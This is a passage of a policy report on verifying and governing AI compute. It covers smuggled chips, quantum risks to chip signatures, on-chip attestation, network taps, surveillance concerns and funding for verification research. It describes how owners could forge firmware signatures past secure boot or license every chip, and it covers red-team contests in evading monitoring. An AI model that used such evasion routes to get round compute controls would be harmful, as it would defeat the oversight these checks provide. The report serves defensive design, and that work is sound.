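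Even 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would be about 300,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in a day. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state with that much hidden computing would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. So this gap may be tolerable in an agreement about the race for the most powerful AI, but it may make a rule against any single run above 10²⁵ operations unenforceable.

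The same question applies to smuggled chips on a smaller scale. At Alexander's price of $40,000 per H100, $160 million buys about 4,000 chips. One network that prosecutors say operated for about eight months could therefore have supplied a cluster larger than the one in the earlier example and able to finish its run in 72 days.

Gomes replies that a scheme doesn't need to cover everything. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allowed old equipment for years while holding new production to a stricter standard. He argues that the ungoverned share of computing will similarly shrink as new chips arrive.

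The old chips' share will shrink, perhaps to the 1/39 calculated earlier, but the analogy leaves out better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after four years each old chip will do 81 times as much towards a fixed capability as it does now, whereas an old refrigerator doesn't become more harmful as it ages. The Montreal approach therefore suits rules about who leads at the frontier. Where the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, governments also have to find, buy back or guard the old chips.

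### Signatures that stop being safe

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had helped find a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two new American encryption standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both belong to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond today's machines. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic saw no practical break but had become somewhat less confident in the standards' long-term security.

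Two days later, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but didn't say which. The agencies judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA still told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported a fast transition in a joint statement (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and also called for an aggressive acceleration of the transition.

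The NSA warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). This warning is directly relevant to AI chips, and buyers who ignore it may have to replace the hardware.

Older signature schemes are vulnerable because a large quantum computer could calculate a private key from the matching public key. On a chip that uses such a scheme, this would break three things:

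- *The start-up check.* An owner who could forge the manufacturer's signature could get any firmware past secure boot, and no update can repair code that runs before the update does.
- *The chip's identity.* The chip's certificate contains its public key, so a forger could calculate the private key without touching the chip. TEE.fail at least requires somebody to open a server.
- *The licence check.* Anyone who calculated the licensing authority's private key could license every chip indefinitely.

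Some chips could switch keys in time. If the firmware allows it, a chip can generate a post-quantum key and sign it with the old one to prove that both belong to the same chip. Owners have to switch before outsiders can forge the old signature, because after that the proof is worthless and an inspector would have to visit each machine. At five minutes per chip, the 3,000 chips in the example would take 250 hours, and all 20.2 million in Epoch's count would take one person about 840 working years.

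The urgency of this is disputed. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised companies to move quickly. Press accounts of the American deadlines also differ. Otto writes that federal agencies must finish by 2030. Matishak and Martin give 2035, but say the most important systems must switch by 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for digital signatures. A chip designed now could well still be in use on any of these dates. New purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027, and anyone commissioning AI chips for verification could reasonably demand the same.

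Anthropic's finding complicates that advice because it concerns the new methods themselves. A chip with ML-DSA fixed in its silicon might have the same problem in ten years that older chips have now. Its owner could replace the algorithm only if the designers had left room for another. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA's requests include enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. That requirement would be hard for Petrie's design to meet, since a security block of fewer than 40,000 transistors has little room to spare.

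Being able to replace an algorithm also creates a risk, because whoever can install a new signature check can install a bad one. A designer could require several parties to approve such a change, or store public keys for two unrelated signature schemes and accept only firmware signed under both. One scheme could rely only on hash functions, which would avoid the mathematics that Anthropic's attack targets. An owner could then load forged firmware only if both schemes were compromised.

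Old commitments are in less danger. A quantum computer would make it easier to find a second file with the same hash, but a 256-bit hash leaves a wide margin. A developer can also rehash its old records with a newer function and deposit the result before anybody breaks the old one. Secrets are harder to protect afterwards. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, which could include model weights intercepted on their way to a server.

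### How each mechanism fares

No mechanism passes all five tests, so none is durable in the sense used here. But they fail different tests, which is a reason to combine them.

| Mechanism | Change of political will | Cheaper training | Copied weights | Chips outside the scheme | Broken cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and licences on the chip | Binds only those without the keys | Works at any size of site | Works on covered chips only | Fails | May require new chips |
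| Network taps and reruns | Operators can remove them, but not secretly | Works until the job fits in a site nobody declared | Works at declared sites only | Works with other makes of chip, if their owners declare them | Operators can replace the equipment |
| Searches for hidden sites | Intelligence services can continue alone | Fails as sites shrink | Fails for home computers | Works for large sites, whatever the make of chip | Hardly affected |
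| Account and agent records | Companies keep some for billing and security | Hardly affected | Works for rented servers only | Works if the service demands credentials | Operators can replace keys |
| Watermarks and signed provenance | Depends on each company | Hardly affected | Users can remove or avoid most marks | Hardly affected | Signers can replace keys, and watermarks have none to forge in public |

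Searches and on-chip mechanisms complement each other best. On-chip mechanisms keep working as sites get smaller and searches fail, but they depend on chip makers and signature schemes, which searches don't need.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Some readers called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the rules mostly concern businesses. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and prove which code they were running. (He isn't a neutral observer, since he wrote some of Plan A's text and has recommended grants for the verification technology it needs.)

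He compares this with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Those rules also require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections, and they annoy doctors and patients but have not produced a dystopia. Chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that regulation would directly add a few per cent to the price of an AI chip. Laptops and phones would stay exempt, because training one frontier model would take an estimated 5–10% of all those in the world.

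The comparison with drug regulation works well for factory inspections and paperwork, but less well for what happens afterwards. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so drug regulation does involve records on individuals. Unlike pills, chips also process private conversations. A drug regulator can close a factory but can't disable pills people already have, whereas under Plan A two governments could halt every data centre, including those that serve countries with no say in the decision.

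The exemption for home computers may not last either. Alexander expects consumer hardware to double in computing power by the mid-2030s, when Plan A suggests capping production or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI. Better algorithms could make such limits necessary sooner. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the share of devices needed to train a model like today's best would fall from 5–10% to about 0.1% after four years. Governments would then have to let that capability spread or extend the rules to machines in people's homes. Critics are right to ask for an answer before anyone builds the system.

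Design can reduce some of these dangers:

- *Limit what leaves the building.* A verifier can receive hashes and a pass or fail, and FlexHEG's designers would combine results from many chips into a single statement, such as that a run stayed below a limit.
- *Keep user records separate.* The body that inspects chips has no need for the names of the people who use them. Companies can hold those names and disclose them on a court order in a particular case.
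- *Share control more widely.* Gomes proposes regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, so that rich countries don't do all the checking.
- *Publish every refusal.* If a licence authority has to log each refusal and its reason where anyone can read it, it can't quietly cut off a critic.
- *Let the lock expire.* A chip could return to normal operation on a fixed date unless the parties renew the agreement.

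Letting the lock expire conflicts with the test of political will, because a government that wants to escape the rule only has to wait. But if the lock never expires, a government that abuses the rule can go on doing so. A lock that expires after about ten years would fit Plan A's timetable, and governments that still wanted it could renew it.

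## What is spent on these mechanisms compared with building models

Worldwide spending on verification and attribution for governance is probably between $20 million and $50 million a year. The range is wide because funders usually announce what they plan to give, rather than what they later grant or what recipients spend. Staff numbers are a better starting point for an estimate, since most of the money in a young research field pays for people.

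### People and grants

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about 40 people came to the field's first workshop. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers attended an event that the American nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a security conference. The programme, described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, also covered formal verification and confidential computing, so many attendees probably work mainly on ordinary computer security.

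If each person costs $300,000 a year including overheads, 50 people cost $15 million and 100 cost $30 million. Equipment may add $5 million, since IFP puts a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at over $3 million. That makes $20–35 million a year for checking chips, checking computations and finding hidden sites. The estimate includes staff regardless of who funds them, so it doesn't need separate figures for DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the UK AI Security Institute, or philanthropic funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving.

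Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, planned to distribute $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, according to *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*. It gave priority to designs that protect privacy, such as a location check that reveals a chip's country but not its exact position. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* is now closed. The grants would mostly pay people who are already in the staff count, so adding the grants would count the same money twice.

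Attribution has separate funding. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, has nearly £50 million for an initiative called Trust Everything, Everywhere. One of its programmes, described in *ARIA Scaling Trust*, offers £200,000 to £2 million per project for tools that help AI agents negotiate and check each other's claims. If the money is spread over four years, the initiative would cost about $16 million a year at $1.30 to the pound. Only part of the initiative would help trace an agent's action to a person. The AI Safety Fund has also called for research on verifying agents' identities.

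ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a larger British programme, has £59 million, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million per team. The programme doesn't belong in the total because the money goes to AI-assisted mathematical proofs that software is secure, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains. Such proofs could make a verification device safer, but they wouldn't show what a data centre computed.

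| Item | Amount | Status | Counted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification staff | 50–100 people | Estimated spending | $15–30 million |
| Test equipment | A few servers and racks | Estimated spending | $5 million |
| Longview's hardware call | $2–10 million | Announced | Included in staff |
| ARIA's Trust Everything, Everywhere | Nearly £50 million | Announced | $0–16 million |
| AI Safety Fund's agent identity call | Unknown | Announced | Left out |
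| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Announced | None, because it has another purpose |

None of the funders' figures is a record of grants made or money spent. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* gives a figure of roughly $100 million a year, apparently for AI safety research in general. Verification is unlikely to receive as much as a third of that, so the true total is probably in the lower half of the range, unless funding has grown substantially since.

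### The gap with model development

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. If verification and attribution receive $35 million, that is about 20,000 times as much. The ratio would be 36,000 to 1 at the low end of the funding estimate and 14,500 to 1 at the high end.

These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference in research effort. Capital spending buys buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and much of it goes to serving customers rather than developing new models. Verification is still limited to research and small prototypes, so there is almost nothing to build yet.

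Staff numbers allow a fairer comparison. Gemini had 1,254 named contributors, about 25 for every person IFP counted in the whole verification field, and GPT-4 had 287, about six for every person. Both figures are for early models from single companies, and several companies now compete at the frontier, so the gap is probably wider now.

The cost of a training run is another measure. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁷ operations on the chips in the earlier example would cost about $1.4 billion, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. That is 40 times the assumed $35 million. The gap is still large on either measure, at tens to one, but far smaller than 20,000 to one.

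Verification can cost less than what it checks, just as an electricity meter costs less than a power station. Whether anybody pays for the missing parts matters more than how spending on verification compares with spending on building models.

### What has a buyer

Companies already pay for much of this technology to protect their data, avoid fraud or reassure customers. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* compares AI services with used cars before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how far a car had been driven. A developer that could prove which safeguards it used might similarly win customers who now stay away.

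| Function | Who pays today | What nobody pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Cloud customers with private data or model weights | Protection against the owner of the machine |
| Customer checks and fraud control | Banks, cloud companies and model companies | Combining records across companies |
| Credentials and logs for agents | Companies that answer for what their agents do | Records that a dishonest operator can't falsify |
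| Proof of which model answered | Companies, as research for their customers | Evidence about other work on the same cluster |
| Detection of hidden training | Research funders only | A product for regulators or treaty inspectors |
| Checks between rival states | Research funders only | A complete system that both states trust |

Anthropic's FlashProve, a research prototype released on 2 November 2026, is an example of what commercial demand can produce. Like zkLLM, it lets a provider prove which model produced an answer without revealing the weights. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that in tests on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, a proof took up 19 megabytes and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds.

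That model has about thirty times as many weights as the largest one that zkLLM handled, although it uses only some of them for each token. Generating a proof took 70–95 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt normally. The ratio for zkLLM was roughly 2,400. The two tests measured different things, so they show a large improvement but not its exact size.

FlashProve is far from a product. It works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and when the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with that version, none matched its top choice at every token. Anthropic describes the code as unmaintained and has announced no plan to use it in its services. Even a finished version would give no evidence about a training run on other machines in the same data center.

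Detectors for hidden training have no commercial buyer because only the operator could install one, and a dishonest operator has no reason to buy something that would expose it. An honest operator benefits only if its rivals install detectors too. IFP gives a similar example about training data. Companies might all be safer if none of them trained on research into making viruses more dangerous, but each would bear the full cost of proving that it hadn't.

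### Requests and responses in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 20 times as many people signed the letter as IFP counted building those tools.

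Experts told Fortune (2026) that the staff turned to government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. They said the laboratories want a neutral check that holds everybody to the same rules at the same time.

IFP answered with detailed proposals. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say that they aren't certain a slowdown would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never arrive. Six of the measures concern verification:

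- A consortium of industry and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would set goals, fund engineers and advise diplomats on what inspectors could check.
- AI companies would donate hardware to shared test sites, where engineers could tamper with prototypes and break them.
- Donors would put up prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as telling training from inference or generating proofs faster.
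- The consortium would build a pilot data centre to find out whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost.
- DARPA would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation for the underlying science.
- Intelligence agencies would improve their ability to find foreign data centres without anybody's cooperation.

DARPA's part is modeled on Project Vela, in which its predecessor, ARPA, developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

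IFP also proposes a contest in which a few national institutes or companies would each get a research budget and a cluster drawing less than about 1 megawatt. The teams would run real AI work on their clusters and make mock agreements about what they could do. Prizes would go to a team that broke an agreement without getting caught, or proved that another team had broken one. This is probably the most valuable of the proposals, because teams that cheat could adapt to the detection methods, which has rarely been possible in the published experiments.

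*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) described the people working on the technology as a small group of engineers. As an example of the scale, Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with 16 H100 chips in two servers at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, how their operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's testers will try to fake attestations, falsify power readings and route traffic through hidden channels. To succeed, the system must detect an unauthorised move of the chips and estimate computing from power draw to within 10% of H100 benchmarks.

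Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale to 100,000. But the test is more realistic than a laboratory demonstration because the servers will run live work.

The laboratories' largest commitment since the letter has been to outside evaluators rather than devices. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its stated training and safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI has since announced that it will also allow some form of embedded evaluators, as Zvi notes in *AI #197*. Evaluators could start quickly and would learn things that a power meter can't measure. But a rival government would have to trust people whose access depends on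 the company they are checking.

The US government's response has been less steady. The head of CAISI, which IFP wants to put in joint charge of the consortium, resigned in July after three months in the job, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The White House accord that technology companies signed in September is voluntary, as Zvi explains in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*.

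### A development programme for $30 million

IFP's essay on hardware-based verification supplies a cost for one version of the missing work, a programme of three years and about $30 million. It would build a FlexHEG-style system with four main parts:

1. The guarantee processor, which encrypts and authenticates data from the AI chip and can run different checks as rules change.
2. An enclosure that detects tampering, wipes its secrets and makes the chip unusable.
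3. A secure way to update the guarantee processor after installation.
4. A lock on the chip's data path, so that data can't bypass the guarantee processor.

At the end, the team would demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions (TRL 5–6) and publish open specifications. Chip makers would then turn the design into a product at their own expense.

A government could run this as a DARPA programme, in which separate teams compete with different designs, or set up a focused research organisation, a temporary nonprofit in which a single team works on one problem. IFP expects the DARPA programme to test more ideas and the single team to move faster. It advises against scattered academic grants, which it thinks would be slow and have too little to do with frontier hardware.

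The budget looks tight. At $300,000 per person, a team of 25 would cost $7.5 million a year and leave $2.5 million for everything else. IFP's later report says that an ideal cluster for prototypes might alone cost tens of millions of dollars, so the programme would depend on donated or borrowed hardware. One of FlexHEG's designers wrote the essay and may be optimistic about how quickly others can build it. A sensible funder would plan to spend $30 million on a prototype worth testing against attackers, and would reserve more money for a second version after someone breaks the first.

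The possible savings are much larger. IFP warns that without good verification, an agreement to slow AI might have to rely on blunt measures such as shutting data centres. David (in Somerville) (2026) likewise argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. If the $725 billion bought equipment that lasted five years, each day of complete shutdown would waste about $400 million of it, more than 13 times the cost of the programme.

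### Whether money is the bottleneck

Cankaya, who works in the field and so has an interest in seeing it grow, describes it as "bottlenecked by talent, funding, and coordination capacity". The evidence on prototypes supports him. Most of the engineering that Amodo graded is not yet active, and Lucid Computing notes that nobody has begun to systematically attack reruns of declared work. A single cluster costing tens of millions of dollars could use up the field's yearly budget.

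A shortage of qualified people would soon limit what more money could achieve. Cankaya is looking for engineers who design reprogrammable chips, data-centre networks and optical circuits, as well as cryptographers and specialists in analog electronics. A programme with $10 million a year could pay about 33 people, two-thirds as many as IFP says now work in the field. Some would come from related fields such as computer security, but they would need time to learn the subject, and companies that build AI hardware want many of the same skills. The same sum would therefore probably achieve more as stable funding over five years than if it were all spent in one.

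Access to working data centres is harder to buy. Lucid needed an operator willing to put experimental devices in the path of its live traffic, where a fault could interrupt service. Money can buy spare servers, which are enough for early attacks on a device but can't reproduce the repairs, changing workloads and customer demands of a large commercial site. The companies that agreed to embedded evaluators could help by opening part of a production cluster to testers, which would cause some inconvenience but cost little.

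Chip makers can block FlexHEG and on-chip metering, which have to be built into the product or alongside it. In September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against slowing AI development and told an audience to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). NVIDIA may still cooperate, since it built attestation when cloud customers wanted it and now requires location monitoring of some foreign customers. Network taps and power sensors need much less from NVIDIA, so its reluctance is no reason to delay work on them.

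The largest obstacle to deployment is that no law or treaty requires anyone to install these systems. The Frontier Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would oblige developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, according to Fist and colleagues. These summaries would be the developers' own accounts, but the Act would create some demand for verification if officials had to confirm them. An international agreement looks further away. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

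Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, gives a reason to spend money on these mechanisms now, even though it could produce equipment nobody wants. In an interview for Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he calls a formal treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. But he expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into a direct deal, and says the technology to verify such a deal with confidence doesn't exist. David (in Somerville) argues less dramatically that readier tools would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely.

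Both arguments are speculative, but the timing supports them. A government can announce an agreement in a day, while even IFP's modest programme would take three years to reach a prototype. Money does seem to be the bottleneck for that stage, since it pays for the engineers and test hardware.

Even if all of the $725 billion went into data centres, installing taps on their outside links would cost less than $73 million, at Cankaya's estimate of under 0.01% of that spending. The four companies spend that much in under an hour, but they have no reason to install the taps until a government or a large customer requires them.
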